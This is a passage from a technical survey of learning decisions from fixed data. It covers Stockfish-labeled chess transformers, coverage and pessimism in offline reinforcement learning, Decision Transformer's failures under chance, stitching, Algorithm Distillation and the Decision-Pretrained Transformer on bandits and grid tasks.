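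In a position with 30 legal moves, a best-move label can carry at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of information. Labeling every move with a value in one of 128 bins can provide up to 30 × 7 = 210 bits. The real difference is smaller because most legal moves are bad and their values are easy to guess.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the targets using 9-million-parameter models and 1 million games. The action-value model solved 83.3 percent of the puzzles, the state-value model 77.5 percent and the best-move model 65.7 percent. In games among the three, the action-value model finished 492 points above the best-move model and the state-value model 257 points above it.

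Part of this advantage came from quantity, since each position supplies about 30 action values but only one state value or best move. When every model trained on 40 million examples, the action-value model beat the best-move model by 252 points and the state-value model beat it by 264. So the larger number of examples explains why action values beat state values, but not why best-move labels did so poorly.

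The value models evaluate the result of every legal move before choosing, while the best-move model runs only once. In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), the Leela Chess Zero team estimates that choosing by value is typically worth about 150 points on puzzles. Some of the 250-point difference may therefore come from how the models choose moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the engine's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but did not test this.

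Best-move labels also took about 30 times as much search to produce as state values, because Stockfish had to evaluate every legal move to find the best one. The labeling program then discarded most of those evaluations.

### Raising the human ceiling

Silver and colleagues warned in the AlphaGo Zero paper that human data may impose a ceiling on a system trained to copy it. The positions in the chess data came from human games, but Stockfish supplied the labels. When a weak player blunders, the model learns Stockfish's assessment of the blunder and of the replies available in the next position, rather than learning to copy the blunder. The 10 million games therefore contain many examples of how to play from a bad position. Pomerleau's driving data lacked comparable examples because the expert stayed in the middle of the road. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer also learns from situations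 that one source produced and another labeled.

Ruoss and colleagues consider a model trained on Stockfish's labels unlikely to play much better than Stockfish, and theirs did not match it. When they gave Stockfish 0.5 seconds per move instead of 0.05 to label positions, a 9-million-parameter model solved 83.3 percent of the puzzles instead of 84.0 percent. At that size, the model's ability to reproduce the labels seems to have mattered more than their quality.

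Training on strong human players does not guarantee a strong model either. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, trained small language models on the games of individual grandmasters, in collections with an average rating of 2,817. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, the models scored roughly 0.6 points per game. The test was also hard because the models had at most about 11,000 games from each player and lost immediately if they made an illegal move. Frisoni and colleagues argue that models trained on thousands of players blend the players' styles and suppress rare but effective moves.

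In one experiment, Ruoss and colleagues sampled training positions as often as they occur in real games, so common openings dominated and puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. Pomerleau had a similar problem with long straight roads. Puzzles favor unusual positions, so the loss in ordinary games may have been smaller.

In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, the 9-million-parameter model's rating fell from 2054 to 1539, even though the rules for moving pieces were almost unchanged. The model had trained on varied positions, but all of them came from games that began with the standard arrangement.

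### Leela and later chess models

Without search, Leela's value network was about 120 points stronger than the supervised transformer. This doesn't show that self-play caused the difference, because the networks also differed in their design and inputs. Ruoss and colleagues describe Leela's network as convolutional, an older design for images, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) identifies it as a transformer with a component specific to Leela.

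The Leela Chess Zero team found that its newer networks solved hard puzzles considerably better than the 270-million-parameter model, although the team took that model's scores from the original paper and used its own sample of puzzles. A comparison between two of the team's own networks is better evidence about the effect of training, because they had the same design. The team credits reinforcement learning with a considerable improvement on the hardest puzzles.

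Better design also made chess transformers stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela team, attributes much of a chess transformer's strength to how it represents the positions of squares relative to one another. Ruoss and colleagues report that Monroe's networks outperformed their own at a similar size with less computation.

*Chessformer* (2026) develops this design and trains it by supervised learning, but the training moves are those that an engine's search favored during self-play. Monroe and colleagues report that the design added more than 100 points to Leela's strength and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Leela searches during those games, so the wins do not show that a network does not need search.

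Others have combined supervised training with a small search. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, trained a network on 5 million of the Stockfish-labeled positions to place those with similar winning chances close together. The program looked for moves leading toward winning positions, keeping only the three most promising at each stage. Its estimated rating was 2115 when it looked two half-moves ahead (one by each player) and 2593 when it looked six ahead. These ratings come from games against weakened versions of Stockfish, so they are not comparable with the tournament ratings above, but the increase shows how much a supervised model can still gain from searching.

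### The cost of the labels

Labeling the chess data took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on one processor. The finished network took 57 milliseconds per move on average, while Stockfish, run as it was for labeling, took about 1.5 seconds. At those speeds, the network would have to play roughly 520 million moves to save as much time as the labeling took, even before counting the time spent training it.

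The chess model is a case of supervised training producing strong play without online reinforcement learning. Its teacher was Stockfish, whose evaluation network had learned from an earlier version that used human rules of thumb about chess. Much of the rest of Stockfish's strength came from search. The model's skill therefore did not simply come from reinforcement learning, as it does when a model learns from a teacher trained that way.

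But Stockfish could label billions of moves because the rules of chess let it calculate exactly where each one leads. It produced every label by trying out continuations on a simulated board. The researchers also had a strong chess engine available, whereas Go had no such engine in 2016, and DeepMind used self-play to build one.

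## What a fixed dataset must contain, 2020 to 2022

A hospital with ten years of treatment records cannot go back and try other treatments. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers worked out what such records must contain for a program to learn good decisions from them. The requirements depend on whether the program copies the recorded actions, estimates their value, or takes the desired reward as an input.

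### Coverage as a number

One way to evaluate a new policy from old records is to reweight the recorded episodes, giving more weight to those the new policy would be more likely to produce. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows why this fails over a long horizon. Suppose a task has a single state and two actions, and the recorded policy chose between them by flipping a coin. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action, the method can only use episodes in which the coin selected that action at every step. If episodes last 100 steps, that happens about once in 10³⁰ episodes, even though a few hundred records of each action would be enough to estimate its average reward.

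The solution is to combine records from different episodes that pass through the same state. The data then need to contain only the individual pairs of state and action that the new policy uses, and not its whole episodes. Theorists measure this with the *concentrability coefficient*. Let d(s, a) be the fraction of steps on which a policy is in state s and takes action a, and let μ(s, a) be the fraction of the data that shows this pair. The coefficient is the largest value, over all pairs, of

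d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built their theory on the coefficient of the best policy, written C*. Take a dataset of ten records from the car in the lane, and treat their proportions as exact:

| State and action | Best policy, d | Dataset, μ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle strip, straight | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
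| Right of middle, left | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Right of middle, straight | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Middle strip, left | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The largest ratio is 2, so C* = 2. Without the single record of steering back from the right, C* would be infinite, however many other records there were. If the best policy had produced the data, the ratio would be 1 for every pair it uses.

Earlier guarantees for offline reinforcement learning usually required the data to cover every policy, meaning that even the worst-covered policy had a finite coefficient. The ten records don't meet this requirement. A policy that keeps steering right would soon reach the far-right strip, which is missing from the data, so its coefficient is infinite. A recording of a perfect driver fails for the same reason, even though it is ideal for cloning.

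The ratio can also be too strict a test. Jiang and Xie explain that if an action's value depends linearly on a few features, the data only need to vary along the features that the policy uses. A model could then learn about one strip from records of another, even where the ratio is infinite. Researchers have since asked similar questions about whole histories of interaction and about language models' answers.

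### Pessimism

An algorithm that estimates the value of each action can overrate actions that appear only a few times in the data. Suppose one button gave an average reward of 0.6 over 400 tries, and another gave 1 on its only try. The second button has the higher average, but this may be luck. For any dataset of at least 500 records, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem with two such options in which choosing the one with the higher average loses nearly 0.3 per choice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

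*Pessimism* means preferring actions whose value is well supported. The algorithm subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of records n grows, and chooses the action with the highest remaining score. With a penalty of 1/√n, the first button scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 and the second scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the algorithm chooses the first. (The penalty in the proofs has the same form but a much larger constant.)

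For a task with many steps, the algorithm repeats the update

Q(s, a) ← r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here r̂ is the average recorded reward, b is the penalty, P̂ is the recorded frequency of each next state s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action there. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Values pass backward from later states to earlier ones and carry the penalties with them, so an action with plenty of records still scores badly if it leads to states with few.

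Coverage of one good policy can therefore be enough. Missing data about bad actions does little harm, since the penalty already discourages the algorithm from choosing them. The algorithm mainly loses reward when the good actions have too few records.

For tasks with S states and N records, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the regret against the best policy is at most on the order of √(SC*/N), ignoring the horizon and logarithmic factors. If the data are nearly expert, with C* exceeding 1 by at most about 1/N, the bound improves to the order of S/N. Ten times as much data divides this second bound by ten, but the first by only about three. The rates differ because an algorithm given mixed data has to compare average rewards, and the error in an average falls as 1/√N. With near-expert data, the main danger is meeting a state that the records missed, and the probability of this falls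 as 1/N.

Cloning expert data also achieves the 1/N rate, but the pessimistic algorithm achieves both rates without requiring an estimate of C*. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that it is optimal for data between the two extremes. A later textbook, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), states that in the general case, coming within ε of the best policy takes on the order of SC*H³/ε² records, where H = 1/(1 − γ), and that pessimistic algorithms need no more than that, up to logarithmic factors.

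Cloning has more trouble with mixed data, even if most of the actions are correct. For example, a controller might meet situation A 80 percent of the time and situation B 20 percent of the time. Of 100 records, 64 show the right action in A, 16 show the right action in B, and 20 show a wrong action in B. So 80 percent of the actions are right, and C* is only 1.25. But the most common action in B is wrong, so a program that copies the most common action in each situation will get B wrong, however many records it receives in these proportions. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that such failures are possible for any C* between 1 and 2. An algorithm that uses the rewards can learn the right action in B from the 16 records' higher rewards.

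### Offline reinforcement learning on expert data

It is less obvious that rewards would help when the data come from an expert. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, studied this for tasks in which the total reward of an episode is at most 1, such as tasks that either succeed or fail. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their bounds on the regret are

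cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N.

If C* is exactly 1, cloning's bound is SH/N, and provably no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Both methods fail in states missing from the data, and the recorded rewards contain no information about those states.

If C* is above 1, the first term in cloning's bound does not shrink as the data grow. With H = 100 and C* = 1.002, that term stays at 0.1. C* can exceed 1 even if the expert never makes a mistake. For example, a deployed robot may start from different positions than it did in the recordings, which changes how often it visits each state.

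Kumar and colleagues also found a possible advantage in tasks with few *critical states*. They call a state non-critical if it has a large set of good actions, each of which lowers expected future reward by at most ε/H compared with the best action, while the remaining actions are clearly worse. A robot in a wide room can take many routes to the door, so its states there are non-critical. Only a few actions work in the doorway, so that state is critical, as is every state on a path along a cliff.

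A cloned policy has to learn the expert's choices in the wide room as carefully as those in the doorway. A policy trained with rewards can learn that many actions in the room are good enough, which makes the room easier to learn. Kumar and colleagues prove that if an episode contains about one critical state, such as the doorway, on average, then one kind of offline reinforcement learning has a regret no greater than cloning's, up to a constant factor, and can do better. But the proof assumes that every state-action pair appears in the data a minimum number of times. An expert who always took the best action would not produce such data, so the theorem applies to an expert whose actions vary somewhat.

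They also suggested making the data worse on purpose. If a noisy expert visits everything that the best policy visits reasonably often, along with some mistakes, the bound for offline reinforcement learning grows with √H, where H is the length of the task, while the bound for cloning the same amount of expert data grows with H. Making the task four times as long then doubles the first bound and quadruples the second. The mistakes are useful because the data also contain their consequences. Pomerleau's shifted images and DAgger also added states that a careful driver avoids, but those states had to be labeled with the right action, whereas offline reinforcement learning needs only the reward.

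For the experiments, Kumar and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic method that keeps its value estimates low for actions outside the data. They compared it with cloning on three multi-stage robotic manipulation tasks, where a scripted program supplied the expert data. The noisy data, in equal quantity, included failed attempts by a noisy version of the program. These are the success rates:

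| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close-open-grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Noisy data helped far more than changing the algorithm on expert data. Tuning also mattered a great deal, although it used only the recorded data. Without tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks, which may explain why earlier comparisons reached conflicting conclusions. On seven Atari games, tuned CQL also beat cloning on expert data and did better still on noisy data.

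Results on other tasks were closer. In four hand-manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, tuned CQL did somewhat better than cloning at hammering, slightly better at handling a pen and worse at opening a door. Both methods scored zero at moving an object. In a medium-sized maze, CQL scored 55.9 percent and cloning 53.2 percent. When the demonstrations began from more varied positions, CQL rose to 67.0 percent and cloning to 55.2 percent.

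Offline reinforcement learning is harder to tune partly because the training target for one state includes the model's own estimate of the next state's value, so an error can feed back into later targets. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which this process diverges even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the right answer exactly. A model that is too simple can usually be replaced with a larger one in ordinary supervised learning, but in value estimation a larger model class may violate convergence conditions that the smaller one met.

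### Asking for a return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, tried to use rewards without estimating values. They trained a transformer by ordinary supervised learning on episodes of mixed quality, but gave it an additional input, the *return-to-go*. This is the total reward that the recorded episode went on to collect from that step:

g_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_H.

The model reads the last several returns-to-go, states and actions, and learns to predict the next action. To use it, an operator enters a high target return. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target and gives the model the result. Because the training data pairs actions with returns, bad episodes are also useful as examples of how to get a low return.

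On standard locomotion datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is an expert's score, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behavior cloning. On four Atari games, it did better than CQL on two, slightly worse on one and much worse on the other. In a task where the player must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third, it succeeded 94.6 percent of the time after training on 10,000 random episodes, compared with 13.3 percent for CQL.

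But Chen and colleagues found that a simpler method, discarding the worst episodes and cloning the rest, did about as well on several of these tasks. On the key task, cloning only the successful episodes gave 95.1 percent. Across eight locomotion and reaching datasets, cloning the best 10 percent of the data averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. However, finding the right percentage takes trial runs, and discarding episodes wastes data, which matters when there isn't much. On the Atari game Breakout, cloning the best 10 percent scored 28.5, while Decision Transformer scored 267.5. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) later found that filtered cloning with a simpler network matched or beat Decision Transformer on robot tasks with sparse rewards.

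### Luck in the data

Suppose a player can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 5, or a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the safe action is much better. In a dataset with 500 plays of each, about 50 of the gambles give a reward of 10, and none of the safe plays do.

With enough data, a return-conditioned model learns how often the recorded player took each action among the episodes with a given return. By Bayes' rule this is

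π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where β is the policy that produced the data. For a return of 10, the probability of gambling is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The model always gambles and earns 1 on average. A million more records would not change this, because everyone who won 10 had gambled. The model has learned which action usually comes before a return of 10, but the player needs to know what return usually follows each action. An algorithm that averages the rewards for each action would get 1 for the gamble and 5 for the safe play.

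In this example, asking for 5 would solve the problem. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which no target works. Suppose, for illustration, that a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but the recorded player took it only 10 times in 100. A bad action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and the player took it the other 90 times. Each action therefore accounts for about nine successes. A model asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. A model asked for 0 chooses the bad action almost every time.

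Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested trained networks on a similar gamble. Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, while CQL scored 1, the best possible score. Their own method, ESPER, groups episodes by what the player did, independently of luck, and labels each episode with its group's average return. In the gamble above, every gambling episode would get the label 1, and every safe episode would get 5. ESPER also scored 1 on their gambling task, and it did better than both other methods at Connect Four against a random opponent and at the puzzle game 2048. Paster and colleagues point out that the problem had been hidden because most of the usual benchmarks, including Atari and simulated locomotion, involve little or no chance.

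### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return conditioning gets close to the target under three conditions:

- The target return occurs in the data with probability at least α from every starting state.
- Each action has a nearly certain result, with a probability of at most ε that the reward or next state differs from the usual one.
- The target falls by exactly the reward earned at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer.

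The shortfall from the target is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H². If the environment is deterministic, ε is 0 and the policy gets exactly the target return, given unlimited data. With H = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1.2 out of a possible 10. A rarer target raises the bound, because a larger share of the episodes that reached it may have done so by luck.

The condition on α can be very demanding even in a deterministic task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one with four states in which a useful target occurs in at most one episode in 10^(H/2). For a horizon of H = 20, that is one in 10 billion. An algorithm that estimates values needs only enough records of each step, which are easy to collect with four states. As in the coin-flip example, a method that depends on whole episodes may need exponentially more of them as the horizon grows.

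They tested this with a point that moves around a flat surface and earns rewards in a goal region at the center. The training data came from a random walk that tended to drift toward the top right. The researchers kept the movements the same and changed only the reward:

- In the *ring of fire* version, the goal paid 1 per step, but a ring around it cost 1. Random walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so episodes with a positive return were very rare. The return-conditioned models failed to earn a positive return.
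- In the *sparse* version, the goal paid 1 and everywhere else paid 0. The return-conditioned models still had difficulty, but less than with the ring.
- In the *dense* version, the reward rose gradually toward the goal. The return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL), one of the two value-based methods in the test.

The other value-based method was sometimes unstable because the random walks did not cover the whole surface. Value-based methods can also struggle when data are scarce. Decision Transformer did better than both value-based methods when trained on 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen. The value-based methods recovered in a longer version of the experiments, with 5,000 demonstrations from a trained expert.

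### Stitching

*Stitching* means joining good parts of different recorded episodes into a better one that nobody recorded. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, explain it with a maze. One recorded path leads from A through E to a dead end. Another starts elsewhere and passes through E on its way to the goal, D. No recorded path goes from A to D, but an agent could get there by following the first path to E and the second from E to D.

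An algorithm that estimates values finds the route by working backward. The second recording shows that E has a high value because it leads to D. The first shows that A leads to E, so A gets a high value too. Filtered cloning keeps only successful episodes, and there are none from A. For a return-conditioned model, a high target return at A is outside the training data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested whether a neural network might still generalize well enough to find the route, using the moving point and a wall. In some recorded episodes the point went upward from the start and missed the goal, while in others it began on the left and reached it. RvS, a return-conditioned model that receives only the current state, did almost as well as the value-based methods. It followed the usual upward path until it reached states where the other episodes showed the way to the goal. Decision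 Transformer failed completely. It also receives the earlier states, and every recorded episode with that beginning had continued to the top.

Adding recordings that went right from the start then made RvS fail too, because the most common first move now led away from the goal. It had apparently succeeded before by copying the usual behavior, not because the high target led it to the right path. One of the two value-based methods also had trouble with these data.

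Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine argue that stitching matters well beyond mazes. For example, several heating controllers may each waste energy in a different way, and a program could combine the best decisions of each. The researchers add that in mazes, a model conditioned on a target location can do much better than one conditioned on a return, since someone can break a long route into intermediate locations. But that requires knowing how to divide the task, which a value-based method can learn from the data.

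Supervised learning can do some stitching if the target changes along the way. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to estimate the highest return-to-go in the data from each state, and uses that as the target instead of subtracting past rewards. In the maze, the program would start from A with a low target, reach E, and then switch to the high target from the second recording. If a different path from A had a slightly better recorded return and never passed through E, this version would follow that path and miss the goal. Liu and colleagues prove that looking several steps ahead can overcome this limit. However, the highest recorded return can still be the result of luck, as in the gamble, where it is 10.

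## Pretraining on optimal actions across many tasks, 2022 to 2023

The methods for fixed datasets learn one task at a time, so a policy trained on records from one maze has to be retrained on new records for a different maze. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained transformers on records from many tasks so that the model could learn an unfamiliar task in context, using the record of its own attempts.

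Supervised pretraining on optimal actions replaces the reinforcement learning algorithm that would otherwise turn a model's attempts at a new task into a better policy. The model still needs trial and error in that task.

### Algorithm Distillation

A reinforcement learning algorithm leaves behind a record of its own progress. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used such records as training data. They ran an ordinary algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy episodes to the last competent ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the actions by minimizing

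−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

over the steps of all the runs. Here oₜ is the current observation and hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is behavior cloning with a long history added to the input.

The history has to span several episodes. The recorded agent hardly improves within one episode, so a model that sees only one can learn only to copy the agent's current behavior. Over several episodes the agent gets better, and predicting its next action requires inferring how well it plays now and how it will play slightly later. When the model acts in a new task with its own history as input, the same prediction makes it improve. Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of this improvement when the input covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

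The main test of Algorithm Distillation (AD) was the Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent sees only its own position and gets a reward when it stands on the goal. The goal moves from task to task, so the agent has to search for it and then remember where it is. In a harder version, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. After training on 2,000 learning histories, AD played almost optimally on combinations of key and door positions that were mostly new to it.

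The same transformer trained only on experts' episodes failed to explore in most settings. An expert that already knows the goal's location doesn't search for it, so its episodes contain no searching for the model to copy. Laskin and colleagues started both models with episodes from a partly trained agent. The expert-trained model kept playing at about that agent's level, while AD improved until it was nearly optimal.

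The paper also compared AD with RL², which uses online reinforcement learning on many tasks to train a network with memory to maximize its total reward over several episodes. AD matched RL²'s final performance in the grid rooms and came within 13 percent of it in a 3D maze with camera images, even though RL² was trained for a billion steps.

The algorithm that AD copied ended up slightly better, but AD needed fewer attempts at a new task. This is partly because the original algorithm ran many copies of the agent in parallel, while AD imitated the history of a single copy. Laskin and colleagues could also speed up AD's learning by keeping only every tenth episode of a history, so that each recorded episode was a bigger improvement on the last.

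However, AD learns to imitate its source algorithm. Lin and colleagues point out that if that algorithm performs poorly, AD won't perform well no matter how many histories it trains on. Generating the histories also takes a lot of compute, since each one is a complete reinforcement learning run.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee and colleagues kept the history as input but changed the label. In AD the label is whatever the source algorithm did next. In the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) it is the action that would have been best, chosen with full knowledge of the task. To make each training example, they:

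1. drew a task τ from a collection of training tasks;
2. collected a record D of interactions in that task, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state;
3. drew a query state s, separately from the record;
4. labeled s with the optimal action a* for task τ.

The transformer receives s and D but not τ. Training minimizes

−Σⱼ log M(a* | s, Dⱼ),

where M is the model's predicted probability and Dⱼ contains the first j interactions in the record. One example therefore trains the model to predict the best action from a little evidence and from a lot. The actions in the record can be random, since the model never has to copy them.

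After training, the weights stay fixed. In offline use, the model receives a record of interactions from the new task and takes the action with the highest predicted probability in each state. In online use, the record starts empty. The model samples each action from its predicted probabilities, and the new interactions are added to the record after each episode.

The trained model searches when it lacks information about where the goal is, even though this loss does not reward exploration. If the goal is in the top corner, for example, every label is an action that moves directly toward that corner.

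### How exploration arises

A bandit is a task with a single state and several options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown. Suppose there are only two possible bandits, A and B, and they are equally likely. In A, arm 1 pays with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2. In B, the numbers are reversed. Now take 1,000 training records that begin with a pull of arm 1:

| | Bandit A | Bandit B |
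|---|---|---|
| Records beginning with arm 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Arm 1 paid | 400 | 100 |
| Arm 1 did not pay | 100 | 400 |
| Label (the better arm) | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |

A model that has just pulled arm 1 and won is in the position of the 500 records in the second row. In 400 of them, or 80 percent, the label is arm 1. If the model gives arm 1 probability p, its average loss on these records is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p),

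which is smallest at p = 0.8. So the model pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.8 and tries arm 2 with probability 0.2.

The same counting works for any history. Before the first pull, the model chooses each arm half the time. After two wins on arm 1, it chooses arm 1 with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. After one win and one loss on arm 1, that probability is 0.5. The model tries both arms while the evidence is weak and settles on one as the evidence grows.

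Each arm's probability of being chosen equals its probability of being the best one, given the results so far. This is posterior sampling, usually called Thompson sampling when applied to bandits. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. The ordinary method requires a programmer to specify how likely each possible task is and update those probabilities after every result, which usually takes too much computation for complicated tasks. DPT learns to approximate the whole calculation from labeled examples.

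### Why the model samples its actions

In the two-arm example, always taking the more probable arm would work at least as well, because the model would learn which bandit it faces equally well from either arm. In most tasks, though, some actions give more information than others.

Russo and colleagues describe a player who has pulled arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, winning 600 and 400 times, and arm 3 only five times, winning twice. If all payoff rates were equally likely beforehand, the arms' probabilities of being the best are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A player who always picks the arm that looks best will pull arm 1 indefinitely, because pulling arm 1 gives almost no information about arm 3. Thompson sampling pulls arm 3 about 18 percent of the time until its payoff rate is clearer, and wastes almost no pulls on arm 2.

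Taking the top choice can also keep a player on a worse arm because of early luck. If three arms pay with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the 0.7 arm pays twice at the start, its estimated payoff will probably stay above the 0.5 assumed for the untried arms. The player may then never try them.

In offline use, DPT takes the action it rates most likely to be optimal, because there are no later rounds in which exploration could help. This can lead it to choose an arm with a lower expected payoff, since its training labels identify the best arm but not how much better it is, like best-move labels in chess. Suppose one arm is known to pay 0.5 on average, while another has a 60% chance of paying 0.6 on average and otherwise pays nothing. DPT would choose the second arm because it is more likely to be the best, even though its expected payoff is only 0.36.

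A model trained on such labels also never learns to give up reward for information. Suppose the two-arm example had a third arm that gives no reward but reveals in one pull which of the other two is better. This arm would not be the optimal action in any training task, so it would never appear as a label, and a well-trained DPT would not pull it.

### Who chose the recorded actions

The 80 percent figure depends on how the training records were collected. In the table, equal numbers of records from A and B began with arm 1, because whoever pulled the arms didn't know which bandit they were playing.

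Suppose instead that an informed expert made the records and pulled the better arm 90 percent of the time. Of 500 records from each bandit, 450 from A and 50 from B begin with arm 1. Arm 1 fails to pay in 90 of the 450 and in 40 of the 50. Among the 130 records that begin with a failure on arm 1, the label is arm 1 in 90, or 69 percent. If a model trained on these records pulls arm 1 at random and loses, it will pull arm 1 again with probability 0.69, although the loss alone should have lowered the probability to 0.2. The probability is too high because a pull of arm 1 in the training data was good evidence that the expert preferred it, whereas the model's own first pull is random and gives no evidence about which arm is better.

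Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) had described this problem before DPT, in *Shaking the foundations*. They simulated an expert on a five-armed bandit who chose the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. The best arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An imitator that treats its own past choices as the expert's will raise its odds that a wrong arm is best even when it pulls that arm and loses. Each pull multiplies the odds in favor of that arm, relative to the true best arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a loss multiplies them by only 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the odds double. In one run the imitator chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. An imitator that counted only the rewards as evidence was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each of its three runs.

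Their remedy was to let the uninformed learner act while an informed expert revealed what it would have done at each step, and to train the learner to predict those actions. They compare this with DAgger, but DAgger corrects a learner that reaches unfamiliar states, whereas here a learner that imitated recorded demonstrations would go wrong even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Ortega and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone are not generally enough if the expert knew something the recording leaves out. This may be another reason why AD's expert-trained counterpart did so badly.

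DPT also takes its actions from an uninformed source and its labels from an informed one. Lee and colleagues call a set of records *compliant* if each recorded action depends only on the current state and the earlier interactions in the record. Random actions qualify, and so does a complete record of Thompson sampling. They prove that all compliant sources that can produce the same records lead to the same ideal model. In principle, careless exploration is therefore as good for training as careful exploration, provided the labels are correct.

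### Results on bandits

Lee and colleagues trained DPT on five-armed bandits whose arms had average rewards between 0 and 1, with some random noise, then tested it on 200 new ones. They compared it with algorithms including UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus of 1/√n to the average reward of an arm pulled n times and chooses the arm with the highest total. Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning instead subtracts a penalty of the same form. Over 500 pulls, DPT's regret was about the same as that of UCB and Thompson sampling. DPT also handled noise levels absent from its training data and arms with binary rewards.

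When given a fixed record instead, DPT again matched Thompson sampling and did better than either choosing the arm with the highest average reward or using the pessimistic rule. But these records were as likely to contain few pulls of the best arm as many, which put the pessimistic rule at a disadvantage.

A second experiment is more informative, because researchers already had good algorithms for simple bandits. Each of the ten arms had two features, and its average payoff was a weighted sum of them. The weights changed from task to task but the features did not, so pulling one arm also gave information about the others. The LinUCB algorithm can use this information if it is given the features. Lee and colleagues generated the training records with a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated. DPT, trained on those records, did far better than that version of Thompson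 sampling and almost as well as LinUCB, without being given the features.

The theory predicts a gain of this kind. Over K pulls, regret grows in proportion to d√K for an algorithm that uses d features, while the bound for Thompson sampling with A unrelated arms grows with √(AK). With two features and 1,000 arms, these are 2√K and about 32√K, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

So DPT can outperform the algorithm that produced its data. AD is not designed to do that in this case, because it would have learned to imitate Thompson sampling, which ignores the features. DPT's extra knowledge comes from its training labels. The researchers knew the best arm in every training task, and across a million examples the labels show which arms tend to be good together.

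Lee and colleagues also deliberately broke the compliance condition by adding different amounts of expert behavior to the training records. The resulting model behaved like the pessimistic rule and did better than ordinary DPT on new offline records that also contained expert choices. Treating recorded actions as evidence of which action is best makes sense when an expert chose them, but it causes problems when the model chose them itself.

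### Results in the Dark Room

For tasks with many steps, Lee and colleagues used a 10-by-10 Dark Room with episodes of 100 steps and a reward for every step on the goal. They trained on 80 of the 100 possible goals and held out the other 20. They collected the records from random walks and generated the labels with a simple rule, which was to move vertically to the goal's row and then horizontally to the goal.

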